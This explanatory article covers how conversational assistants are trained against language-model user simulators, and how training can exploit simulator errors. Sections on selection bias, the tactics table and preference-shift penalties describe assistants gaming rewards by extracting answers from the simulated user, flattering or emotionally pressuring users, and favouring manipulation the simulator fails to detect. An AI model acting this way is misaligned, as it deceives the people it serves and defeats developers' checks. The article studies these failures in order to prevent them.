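# How conversational agents exploit simulated users during training

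## What is a simulated user, and how is an assistant trained on one?

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a program that plays the person's role in a conversation with a computer system. Researchers have used simulators for decades to develop booking lines, search tools and other conversational systems. Today the simulator is usually a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text, and it is paired with a chat assistant built on another language model. The simulator may write the user's messages, rate the assistant's replies as a user would, or both.

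Developers use simulated users to test assistants and, increasingly, to train them. Training adjusts the assistant until it earns high scores in conversations with the simulator. These scores are useful only if they carry over to conversations with people, and sometimes they do not. In simulator exploitation, the assistant raises its score through behaviour that works because the simulator differs from people. An assistant can also learn to flatter, mislead or pressure the simulated user, which may work just as well on a real person with the same weakness.

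### Why developers simulate users

An assistant could instead learn by talking with real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for using simulated users: the conversations are cheap, developers can produce as many as they want, and nobody has to deal with a half-trained model. The last reason matters more in some settings, such as mental health. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator built to test Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, and notes that live testing may expose users to poor system behaviour. Most of the team works for Slingshot AI, but the point needs little independent support, since some people who write to such a chatbot are in crisis.

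Suh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used about 100,000 simulated conversations to train one small assistant. The training took roughly three days on eight graphics processors. They then recruited 283 people to test some of the results. If those people had also supplied the training conversations, each would have had to hold about 350 for just one of the study's sixteen main training runs.

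Records of real conversations can't fully replace a simulated user, because they only show how users responded to the replies an earlier assistant gave. If the assistant in training gives a different reply, the record contains no user message that follows it. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) made this argument about spoken dialogue systems in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*. Data was also scarce in that field: collections typically held about a thousand annotated dialogues, while one research group was working with some 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states. Chat logs have since grown enormously, which eases the shortage, but they still don't show where an untried reply would have led. Developers can use them, however, to train an assistant one reply at a time.

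Developers currently use simulated users both to train assistants and to test them. As examples of training, Suh and colleagues cite CollabLLM, a method that teaches assistants to collaborate over many turns, and a tutoring system trained on a language model that plays the student. For testing, the benchmark τ-bench has a language model play an airline or shop customer while the system under test handles the request. Developers also use simulated users to generate synthetic conversations as examples for other models to imitate (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*).

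Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, argue that a simulator for training should act as real users would in the same situation, whereas a simulator for testing should predict how well a system will perform with real users. In their experiments, one simulator sometimes did better than another by the first standard but worse by the second. So a simulator's success in testing is not enough to show that it is suitable for training.

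### From agendas to language models

Bernard and Balog trace user simulation to information retrieval research in the 1970s, and its use in dialogue systems to a few decades later. The early dialogue simulators were crude. One chose the user's next move based only on the system's last move, and *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) points out that a user simulated this way does not behave coherently.

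The best-known remedy was to give the simulated user a goal and a list of moves it had yet to make. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) did this for a tourist information service in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. Their simulated user draws a random goal, such as finding a bar in the town centre that serves beer and getting its name, address and phone number. It converts the goal into a stack of pending moves, called the agenda, with a goodbye at the bottom. On each turn it takes one or more moves from the top, and the system's replies can add new ones. In the sample dialogue, the system offers a wine bar and asks about price. The simulated user puts a correction about the beer on top of the stack and a statement about price beneath it, so it makes the correction immediately and states the price a turn later.

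Schatzmann and colleagues trained their dialogue system on this program, giving it 20 points for completing the task and subtracting one for every turn, so a successful six-turn dialogue earned 14. During 60,000 simulated dialogues, the average score levelled off at about 14 after some 25,000. Then 40 people tried the system in 160 dialogues, and 145 of these (90.6%) ended with a correct venue, even though the speech recogniser had a word error rate of almost 30%. The test showed that a simulator with hand-set parameters could train a usable system in a domain where users had few kinds of thing to say. It included no rival system, so it could not show that the trained system was the best possible.

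Later papers often call the agenda method rule-based, as *MUSE* (2026) does, though *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) objects that it is a probabilistic framework. Either way, someone must write down which moves exist and what triggers them, and *MUSE* notes that this work is laborious and hard to extend to new domains. The approach is unworkable for open-ended chat. In the 2010s, neural networks trained on recorded dialogues removed some of the manual work, but realism remained a concern. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) named the gap between simulators and humans as the major limitation of training with simulated users.

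Large language models removed most of the remaining handwork, because a developer can now describe the user in ordinary prose. *ARGUS* (2026), however, again builds its simulator around an agenda. Developers mostly use one of two approaches.

The more common approach is a role-playing simulator, an ordinary assistant model given written instructions, called a prompt, to act as a user. Suh and colleagues took their prompt from CollabLLM. It contains a description of the task, the user's goal, the conversation so far and a list of guidelines. The guidelines include the line "You are NOT an AI" and instructions to make vague requests early on, put in little effort, and occasionally misspell words or get dates wrong. In another version, the researchers drew one of several personas for each conversation, including an impatient user and a careless typist who makes an error in roughly one word out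 of five. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing systems that recommend products or films in conversation, builds its prompt from similar parts and offers a variant that uses a separate prompt to decide whether the user continues or stops.

The goal in such a prompt can be elaborate. Mehri and colleagues divide it into tasks (book a flight), requirements (add a checked bag), preferences (the cheapest fare), facts about the user (a home city or a bad mood), and rules of conduct (reveal little about oneself).

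A fine-tuned simulator, by contrast, is a language model trained further on what real users wrote. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, built one called UserLM from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. Assistants normally learn to produce the assistant's side of a conversation, whereas UserLM learned to predict the user's side. The researchers first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise what each user wanted, so that the simulator could later take a goal as input. They had to keep the summaries loose because a simulator with no goal couldn't be steered towards a task, and one with a fully detailed goal merely repeated the details. They also added a special marker for the end of a conversation, since real users tend to leave without announcing it.

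Suh and colleagues trained their fine-tuned simulator the same way. One of their training examples begins with the user request "To make the following website as an PDF", which is not how an assistant model writes by default. The simulator didn't need instructions to make mistakes like this because its training data contained them.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number, called the reward, that rates the outcome, and changes so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. The program's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A chat assistant's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply, given the conversation so far. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt, here a conversation from the first message to the last.

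Suppose the user's goal is a funny, one-minute farewell speech for a colleague, with no jokes about his age. In the Berkeley study, a language model produced such goals in advance by summarising real WildChat conversations. The simulator receives the goal in its prompt, but the assistant does not.

The simulated user asks for a short speech for someone who is leaving the office, and the assistant knows nothing else about the task. In one attempt, the assistant writes a warm four-minute speech with a joke about grey hair. The simulated user complains about the length, the assistant shortens the speech but keeps the joke, and the conversation ends. In another attempt, the assistant first asks how long the speech should be and whether anything is off limits. The simulated user answers from its hidden goal (about a minute, nothing about the person's age), receives a draft that meets both requirements,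 and ends the conversation.

To score conversations like these two, Suh and colleagues used LLM judges, which are language models that receive a conversation with a scoring guide and return a mark. The judges also receive the hidden goal, so they can mark the grey-hair joke as a failure even if the simulated user never objected to it. Under the guide, they rate from 0 to 10 how well a response addresses the user's intent and how useful and clear it is. Two judges score each conversation, and the reward is the average of their marks. Suppose the first attempt gets 4 and the second gets 9.

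The last step is to update the assistant using group relative policy optimisation, which compares several attempts that share a starting point. It makes the replies in attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and those in attempts that scored below it less probable. In the speech example, the assistant becomes a little more likely to ask before it writes. Before each round of updates, the Berkeley team ran five attempts from each of 64 starting points, or 320 conversations in all, and they repeated this for about 300 rounds. A conversation ended when the simulator produced its end marker or after five user messages, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. When the simulator had a persona, all five attempts in a group got the same one, so that the assistant would not lose points for drawing the impatient user.

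| Part | Does its input include the hidden goal? | What it produces | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | Yes | The next user message, or an end marker | No |
| Assistant | No | A reply | Yes |
| LLM judge | Yes | A score for the conversation | No |

Withholding the goal from the assistant mirrors ordinary use, where people rarely say everything they want at the start. As the last column shows, training changes only the assistant, while the simulator and the judges stay fixed throughout the run.

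Let *z* be the user's hidden goal, *oₜ* the conversation through the user's *t*-th message, and *aₜ* the assistant's reply. The assistant's policy is a probability distribution π(*aₜ* | *oₜ*), which is not conditioned on *z*. The simulator is another distribution, P(*uₜ₊₁* | *oₜ*, *aₜ*, *z*), over the next user message *uₜ₊₁*. Together they generate a trajectory τ, which receives a reward R(τ, *z*). The aim of training is to find the policy π with the highest expected reward, E[R(τ, *z*)], averaged over goals and the random choices of the policy and the simulator.

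The expected reward that training maximises therefore depends on the simulator. Bernard and Balog make this explicit by including the user's policy in their formula for the best assistant. If people replace the simulator, P changes, so the same assistant has a different expected reward and another assistant may be best. The difference between results with simulated users and with people is called the sim-to-real gap.

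### Writing the user's messages and giving the user's feedback

A simulator can fill either or both of the user's two roles in the formula. It can write the user's next message, which makes it what reinforcement learning calls the environment's transition function, the rule that determines which situation follows from an action. It can also supply the user's feedback, which then serves as the reward.

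The agenda-based program of 2007 only played the user's side of the conversation, and a fixed rule set the reward based on success and the number of turns. The simulated user in the Berkeley study also only conversed, and judges did the scoring. In other experiments, the simulated user also gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the assistant trains on that rating. People loosely call all of this "training on simulated users", but the opportunities for exploitation differ.

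The assistant that learned to ask about length and taboo subjects did so with a simulator that answers questions patiently. If real users find the questions tiresome and leave, the error is in the transition function. A more accurate judge would not fix it, because the judge would still be scoring conversations in which the user stayed. The judge can also be wrong when the simulator's messages are perfectly lifelike. If the judge gives long answers higher scores, the assistant will learn to pad its speeches, whatever the simulated user says about them. Suh and colleagues list this among the known biases of LLM judges, along with a preference for a judge's own output. They guarded against judge errors by scoring the trained assistants on a separate benchmark with three judge models that had taken no part in the training.

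Simulating the user and scoring the conversation are not fully separate jobs, because the judge scores a conversation that the simulator half wrote. Suh and colleagues found that the same judges gave higher scores to conversations with their role-playing simulators, which were more cooperative, than to conversations with their fine-tuned one. A compliant simulated user can therefore inflate the reward even if it doesn't assign the reward itself.

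## Why does training find a simulator's errors?

Let V(π) be the expected reward that an assistant with policy π would earn from real users. Let e(π) be the simulator's error for that policy, positive when the simulator is too generous. Training raises the sum of the two:

V_sim(π) = V(π) + e(π)

An assistant can increase this sum by serving users better or by steering towards conversations where the simulator's errors raise the reward. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two, so reinforcement learning strengthens both. This can happen even if the simulator is well built and the assistant has no information that its user is simulated.

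### Selecting on error

Suppose a developer tests several conversational strategies on a simulator and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that every strategy is worth 0.50 with real users, and that the simulator's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.10. The winner's simulated score will average about 0.65 with 10 strategies, 0.75 with 100, and 0.82 with 1,000, although its value with real users is still 0.50.

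Picking the highest-scoring strategy creates a bias even though the simulator's errors in this example cancel across the strategies, and the bias grows as the search widens. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same effect from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several noisy scores is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. The second name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

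Equal true values are an extreme case. If the strategies' true values also vary, with the same standard deviation as the errors (0.10), the best of 100 will score about 0.85 and have a true value of about 0.68, so half of the apparent gain is real. Selecting on a flawed score can therefore still improve an assistant. The real gain depends on how much the strategies differ in true value compared with how much the errors differ.

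Reinforcement learning changes one policy in small steps rather than choosing among 1,000 independent strategies. Neighbouring policies share most of their errors, so the figures above can't predict how large the bias will be in a real training run. Random noise in single scores tends to average out over many updates, such as the 300 or so rounds in the Berkeley study, but a consistent error, like a simulated user who never tires of questions, pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

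More simulated conversations won't remove a consistent error either. They give the developer a more precise estimate of V_sim(π), which is the wrong quantity. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) makes a similar point about policies for targeting discounts or matching refugees to cities. Researchers who design such policies often fit a predictive model to past data, use it to find a better policy, and then use a model again to estimate how much better the policy is. Of the 55 recent papers that Bastani and colleagues surveyed, 53 did this.

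Bastani and colleagues built an artificial refugee-matching problem in which no policy could beat random assignment. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range that published studies had reported for real refugees. Bastani and colleagues also showed that accurate, well-calibrated models don't prevent such false gains, even when researchers use separate data to choose and evaluate the policy. Separate data removes errors due to chance, but two models of the same kind can share a bias even when they are fit to different data. For the same reason, a developer who tests a trained assistant in fresh conversations with the same simulator will see the inflated score again.

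### How small errors grow over a conversation

In a conversation, one wrong simulated message affects everything that follows. If a real user would have closed the window after the assistant's third question but the simulated user answers it, the rest of the conversation is one that would not have taken place, and the assistant still trains on it. If each simulated message has a 1% chance of departing from what the person would have done, about 5% of five-turn conversations and 10% of ten-turn conversations will contain at least one departure.

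A result called the simulation lemma turns this into a limit on the error. Kearns and Singh first proved it in 2002, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a version for dialogue:

|V(π) − V_sim(π)| ≤ R_max × Σ (H − *i*) δ*ᵢ*, summed over turns *i* = 0 to H − 1

Here H is the number of turns, R_max is the largest possible reward for one turn, and δ*ᵢ* is the simulator's error at turn *i*. This error is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that people and the simulator give to each possible next message, averaged over the conversations that real users would have with this assistant. The factor is H − *i* because an error at turn *i* can distort the rewards on all the remaining turns.

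One departure in 100 corresponds to a δ of 0.02. If R_max is 1, the limit is 0.30 for a five-turn conversation and 1.10 for a ten-turn one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit. Wang and colleagues emphasise this quadratic growth, but it depends on the assistant collecting a reward on every turn. When a judge gives one mark at the end, as in the Berkeley study and in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the same proof gives a limit of R_max times the plain sum of the errors. That limit grows linearly, from 0.10 for five turns to 0.20 for ten.

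The lemma assumes that rewards are bounded, that real and simulated conversations use the same reward function, and that the policy stays fixed during the comparison. It gives an upper bound on the difference between real and simulated rewards. The actual difference may be smaller because errors in opposite directions may cancel.

The ceiling is also useful only when δ is small. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people often blame accumulated error for failures more likely caused by a one-step error that never met the theory's requirements. User simulators can easily have this problem. If 30% of people would leave at a given turn and the simulated user always stays, δ at that turn is at least 0.6, even if the simulated messages sound natural.

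### Why accuracy on logged conversations is not enough

A developer can check a simulator against logged conversations, but the logs come from an earlier assistant, while the errors in the lemma are averages over conversations with the new one. Suppose the earlier assistant put emotional pressure on the user in one conversation out of 1,000, and the simulator always mispredicts how the user responds to pressure but gets everything else right. Its accuracy on the logs is 99.9%. If the simulated user gives in to pressure where people would not, training may produce an assistant that applies pressure in 800 conversations out of 1,000. The same simulator would then be right in only 20% of conversations.

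Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call this failure "simulator exploitation" in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, and propose training the simulator against the policies that expose its largest errors. The 2022 survey gives a second form of the simulation lemma in which accuracy on logged data does limit the error, but the limit includes an extra term for the distance between the old policy and the new one, which grows as training changes the assistant.

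In principle, a developer could replace the simulator with reweighted logs, counting only the cases where the old policy did what the new one would do. Bastani and colleagues regard this as the gold standard when past decisions were random, but warn that its estimates become very noisy when there are many possible actions. A chat assistant can write a practically unlimited number of replies, so almost no logged reply will match one the new policy would write.

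*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of coding agents, tests separately whether a simulator reproduces recorded replies and whether it responds sensibly to a different agent. When simulators failed the second test, a recurring fault was asking for extra work that the real user had never requested, such as another run of the checks.

A simulator built from logs can also underestimate a new agent's success rate. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two products. Customers buy the first 80% of the time when an agent recommends it, and the second 20% of the time. The logs come from an agent that recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations end in a purchase. A developer labels each conversation by its outcome, trains a simulator to act out a given label, and draws labels at the logged rate. A new agent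 that recommends only the first product has a true success rate of 80%, but its simulated rate stays at 50% because the simulator is given the outcome before the agent does anything.

The same fault can affect labels that look like personality traits. If the old agent gave poor answers, an annotator may label its customers as easily frustrated, and customers simulated from those labels will then lose their temper with a good agent too. A summary of the user's goal carries some of this risk when a model writes it from the whole conversation, because users may form part of their goal in response to what the assistant offers. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend conditioning the simulator only on facts fixed before the conversation, or on a state that it updates each turn from the conversation so far.

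A robot simulator can pass its checks on recorded data and then fail in training. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move, so that a walking policy can train on the predicted motion. In a pilot, Singh trained policies inside three rebuilt versions of the network and inside the developers' released version. Policies trained in the rebuilt versions earned higher returns inside the simulator (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07 for the released version). In a separate physics model, however, all three of those policies fell in every episode, while the policy from the released version fell in 10%.

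The rebuilt networks were trained on a recording of 10,000 time steps of walking with no falls, and they almost never predicted a fall. The failed policies had also moved into states and commands far from any in the recording. Singh used no hardware, so the result is about transfer from a learned simulator to a physics simulator. Chat logs could have a similar gap if they contain few users who realise that the assistant has misled them.

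### Tactics that work on the simulator, on people, or on both

It helps to ask separately whether each tactic raises the reward from simulated users, people, both or neither, because the gap between V_sim and V does not show whether an assistant's behaviour is good for anyone.

| Works on the simulator | Works on people | Likely effect of training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The assistant learns it, and the gain disappears with real users | Asking eight questions before starting to write |
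| No | Yes | The assistant doesn't learn it, or loses it | Admitting doubt, if people value this and the simulator ignores it |
| Yes | Yes | The assistant learns it, and the gain carries over | Solving the problem, but also flattery |
| No | No | The assistant avoids it | Ignoring the request |

Wang and colleagues describe how an assistant could succeed by drawing the solution out of its simulated user. The simulator has the correct answer in its prompt, and they report that role-playing simulators tend to accept wrong work or reveal the answer too early. The assistant would then pass even a strict check of the final answer, but the tactic wouldn't work on a person who came for help, because that person wouldn't have the answer.

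In their document-editing experiment, training with a role-playing simulator lowered the assistant's score from 32.2 to 26.1 on a measure of overlap with the target text, while training with a simulator they had fine-tuned raised it to 34.6. The drop is consistent with exploitation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. On mathematics, training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%. A larger language model, rather than a person, played the user in the final test. The same model had produced the conversations used to train the fine-tuned simulator, which gave that simulator an advantage.

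The assistant may stop using tactics that work on people but not on the simulator. This change is harder to notice because the simulated score will not drop, so only a comparison with real users could reveal it.

The most troubling tactics are harmful ones that work on both. Let B(π) stand for the actual benefit to users, on the same scale as the reward. The simulated reward then splits into three parts:

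V_sim(π) = B(π) + [V(π) − B(π)] + [V_sim(π) − V(π)]

The first bracket is the amount by which people's approval overstates their benefit, and the second is the simulator's error. A more realistic simulator reduces only the second. If people reward flattery, a perfect simulator will too, and the assistant will learn to flatter with no sim-to-real gap in its scores. Equal satisfaction among simulated and real users therefore doesn't rule out manipulation.

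The yes and no entries in the table are also matters of degree. A tactic that works on most simulated users but only 2% of real people belongs mostly in the first row, because it will disappoint the average user, though it could still seriously harm the 2%.

### Narrow training and misled judges

Even an assistant that has exploited no simulator errors can do worse with real users than with simulated ones, because it may have practised with too few kinds of user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained assistants to complete tasks for simulated users who supplied all the necessary information. When the simulated users held some of it back, task success fell by about 11 percentage points for both model sizes tested.

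The training scores in that experiment may have been accurate for people who state everything at once, as some do, but the assistant had little practice with anyone else. By contrast, an assistant that exploits simulated users loses the reward even with real people who resemble them in every respect the developer specified.

Narrowness and exploitation call for different remedies. With the paper's own training method, the smaller assistant scored 84.1% with fully informative users after training on users who withheld information, about the same as the 82.3% it scored after training on informative users directly. So a harder mix of users can fix narrowness, at least among simulated users. It may do nothing about exploitation if one language model plays every persona and they all share its errors, so that an impatient user and a careless typist believe the same false claim, for example. Narrowness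 can also return through mode collapse, in which a simulator keeps producing much the same user whatever the developer asks for.

A misled judge is a separate problem, and a developer can detect it by replacing one part of the training setup at a time. If people who know the user's goal score the existing simulated conversations much lower than the LLM judge did, the judge is the problem. If real users replace the simulator and the same judge gives lower scores, the problem is more likely the simulated user. The first check can fail because a persuasive but wrong answer may also mislead human raters.

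### Penalising changes in what users want

An assistant can satisfy a user by changing what the user wants. A developer might try to prevent this by setting the reward to satisfaction minus any shift in the user's preferences that the simulator reports. The table compares two replies under this rule.

| Reply | Satisfaction | True shift | Score if the simulator registers the true shift | Score if the simulator reports a shift of 0.05 |
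|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Manipulative | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The penalty makes the honest reply score higher when the simulator is accurate, but the manipulative reply scores 0.20 higher when the simulator misses most of the shift. The manipulative reply takes the lead once the reported shift falls below 0.25, so the penalty works only if the simulator detects more than about five-eighths of the true shift.

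A heavier penalty doesn't help when the simulator reports 0.05 for both replies, because both lose the same amount. If it reports 0.10 for the manipulative reply, a penalty more than four times as heavy would put the replies back in the right order. But it would also penalize the small shifts that come with honest information more than four times as heavily.

The selection argument also applies to the penalty on reported shifts. A reported shift is the true shift plus an error, so training now favours replies whose shift the simulator underestimates. The penalty discourages only the manipulation that the simulator detects, so the assistant may end up using the forms that are hardest to detect.

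*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops a penalty of this kind for recommenders, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products people see. A recommender can increase engagement by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The researchers wanted to estimate these shifts before a new recommender reached the public.

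The researchers first trained a model of the user on 7,500 interaction histories, each ten choices long. The histories contained only what a real platform would record: the items on offer and the item the user picked. The model learned to infer the user's current preferences and to predict how they would change under a different recommender. For this, the researchers had to assume they knew how preferences lead to choices. They assumed that the better an item fits the user's preferences, the more likely the user is to pick it. A moderately wrong rule did little damage in their tests.

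They also had to decide which changes were acceptable, since people's tastes change anyway. They used two reference points: the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop if the recommender showed items at random. The training objective added up each chosen item's value under the user's current preferences and under each reference point. An item that appeals only to a user whose tastes the recommender has changed has a low value under both reference points.

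The "real" users in the experiment were also simulated, with preferences that changed according to a model from economics, so Carroll and colleagues could compare the learned user model with the truth. They trained one recommender on engagement alone and another on the full, penalised objective, both inside the learned model. On the three values combined, the engagement-only recommender scored 3.36 with the "real" users, but the learned model's estimate was 7.17. The penalised recommender scored 15.52, against an estimate of 15.15. The learned model ranked the two correctly, and the penalty worked as the researchers intended.

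The learned model's large error for the engagement-only recommender lay almost entirely in its estimate of the value under the random-recommender preferences, which was 1.48 when the truth was −1.83. It estimated current engagement accurately, at 6.49 against a true 6.40, but missed much of the harm. The penalised recommender, whose training did depend on the estimate under random-recommender preferences, showed no such error (4.41 against 4.43).

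That good result came from a restricted search. Carroll and colleagues let the recommender choose among only six ways of composing the list of items, which left it little room to find shifts that the model would miss. A chat assistant has far more ways to influence a user, and no known rule connects a user's preferences to the messages the user writes. A simulated user might keep stating its old opinion in a conversation that would have changed a person's mind. A penalty in chat therefore depends on the simulator's persuadability, meaning how its beliefs and preferences change in response to messages, and by how much.

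## How do simulated users behave differently from people?

Researchers can measure a simulator's errors by giving people and simulated users the same tasks with the same assistant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the airline or shop customer in τ-bench, a role normally played by a language model. Three separate groups of participants each worked through all 165 tasks, and 31 simulators then attempted the same tasks. The assistant was GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that could look up and change bookings and orders.

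### The same customer-service tasks with people and simulators

Zhou and colleagues compared four aspects of the customer's behaviour: writing style, how much information each message contains, how the customer handles uncertainty and clarification, and how the customer reacts when something goes wrong. They measured each with simple counts, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If *M* is the simulator's value and *H* is the value for people, the score for that count is

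100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

The score is 100 when the two values match. GPT-4o used a polite word in 49.0% of its messages and people used one in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The researchers' User-Sim Index averages the four behaviour scores with two others. One compares the assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty, and the other compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the assistant. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another.

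The table shows some of the differences between GPT-4o and people, measured as a share of the customer's messages. The study didn't train any assistants, so the last column is an inference about what training on each difference could reward.

| What the customer does | GPT-4o | People | Assistant behaviour this could reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% | Relying on complete answers instead of working out fragments |
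| Uses a polite word | 49.0% | 15.3% | Almost anything, if the judge mistakes thanks for satisfaction |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | Making decisions on the user's behalf |
| Changes the request or the approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | Failing at a request until the user suggests another |

In one airline task, the assistant and the customer got stuck on which reservation to change. The human customer repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the assistant to go ahead with the bags on another one. In a shop task, a person returning an air purifier gave details only when asked and took eight turns, while GPT-4o took three. An assistant trained with such a forthcoming customer gets little practice at finding out missing details.

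The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, and the counts are rough. For instance, the reaction counts cover all of the customer's messages, not just those that follow a mistake by the assistant. The participants were also playing a part, and a person with a real flight to change might be less patient than any of them.

The simulated customers also made the assistant look more capable. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The researchers had not trained the assistant against any of these simulators, so the simulators overestimated its success by up to 14 points even before it could learn to exploit them.

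Asking the simulator to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back, and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on those tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work.

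### How simulated users rate the assistant

After each conversation, the participants rated the assistant in a survey. Zhou and colleagues then had language models rate it too and looked most closely at GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's average rating was 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point question about whether the assistant seemed human-like, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using the assistant again. But GPT-5.1 rated task success slightly lower than people did, so the paper overstates its result when it describes simulated feedback as uniformly more positive.

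How much GPT-5.1 inflates a rating depends on what it is rating. An assistant trained on these ratings could therefore be rewarded more for seeming pleasant, and less for finishing the task, than it would be with people's ratings. Inflating every rating by the same amount would do little harm in training, because group relative policy optimisation only compares attempts with one another.

τ-bench's own reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A program checks whether the final database matches the expected result and gives a 1 or a 0. This reward had little to do with what people thought of the conversation. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. The association between the reward and people's judgement of success was 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of efficiency and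 overall quality were nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

People may have been wrong when they disagreed with the program. A customer can't see the database, so they may leave happy with the wrong booking. But the program gives the same score of 1 for completing a request and for correctly refusing one, and later audits found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. An assistant could learn to treat customers badly if it is trained only on the database check, or to sound successful even when it has failed if it is trained only on customers' impressions.

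### Why assistant models make easy users

Most of these simulators are assistant models playing a role, and they keep an assistant's habits. Developers train such models to give complete, well-organised, polite and clear replies. An assistant also answers whatever the user sends, follows when the user changes direction, and doesn't leave the conversation. A real customer may be vague, stubborn or in a hurry. Prompting the model to act like such a customer doesn't undo its training.

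Naous and colleagues tested how reliably simulated users stay in their role when the assistant is unhelpful. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in only 39% of 2,000 such conversations, and tried to answer the question itself in the rest. UserLM-8b, the larger version of their fine-tuned simulator, stayed in the role in 94%. Training with GPT-4o as the user could therefore reward an assistant for asking users to answer their own questions.

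In a second test, the assistant says it doesn't know the answer and suggests another topic. When playing the user, GPT-4o stuck to its original question 71% of the time, compared with 95% for UserLM-8b. Training with a simulated user as easily diverted as GPT-4o would reward an assistant for steering people away from hard requests.

GPT-4o was also very poor at ending conversations where real users did. It scored 1.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and premature endings, while UserLM-8b scored 63.5. When the user never leaves, an assistant loses nothing by giving an incomplete answer that needs a follow-up.

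The evidence suggests that making a model a better assistant doesn't reliably make it a better simulated user. Naous and colleagues go further and conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but their results are mixed. GPT-4o did much worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the three tests just described, but better on the other three, which measured the variety of its opening messages, how natural they sounded, and how far it put the goal into its own words. Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's general ability and its User-Sim Index, except among OpenAI's GPT models, where stronger models tended to be better simulators.

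Naous and colleagues found more direct evidence that assistant training makes models worse at simulating users. They fine-tuned some simulators from models that had only learned to continue text, and others from models that were already assistants. The first group predicted real users' messages better, even though both groups were fine-tuned on the same conversations.

### How simulated users react to a bad assistant

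An assistant may behave badly at some point in training, so a simulator needs to react realistically to bad service. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with one of two assistants. The good assistant was told to be helpful and had a working product search. The bad one was told to misread keywords and dwell on trivia, and its search used incomplete product descriptions. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn. Their average frustration score was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one.

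The researchers, who work at Google, built three simulators from the company's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which allowed it to quit if the simulated user became too annoyed. The second also received three similar human conversations as examples at every turn. They fine-tuned the third on the human conversations. To test whether the second and third simulators could handle an unfamiliar assistant, the researchers gave them only conversations with the good assistant to learn from, then paired them with the bad one.

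Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in Google's blog post on *ConvApparel* that two simulators became more frustrated with a confusing assistant, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as the human shoppers had. A third simulator, which had only a prompt, mostly stayed polite and patient. If the reward depends on the user's mood, a confusing assistant will receive almost as much reward from a simulator like this as a helpful one would, and training will do little to remove the confusion.

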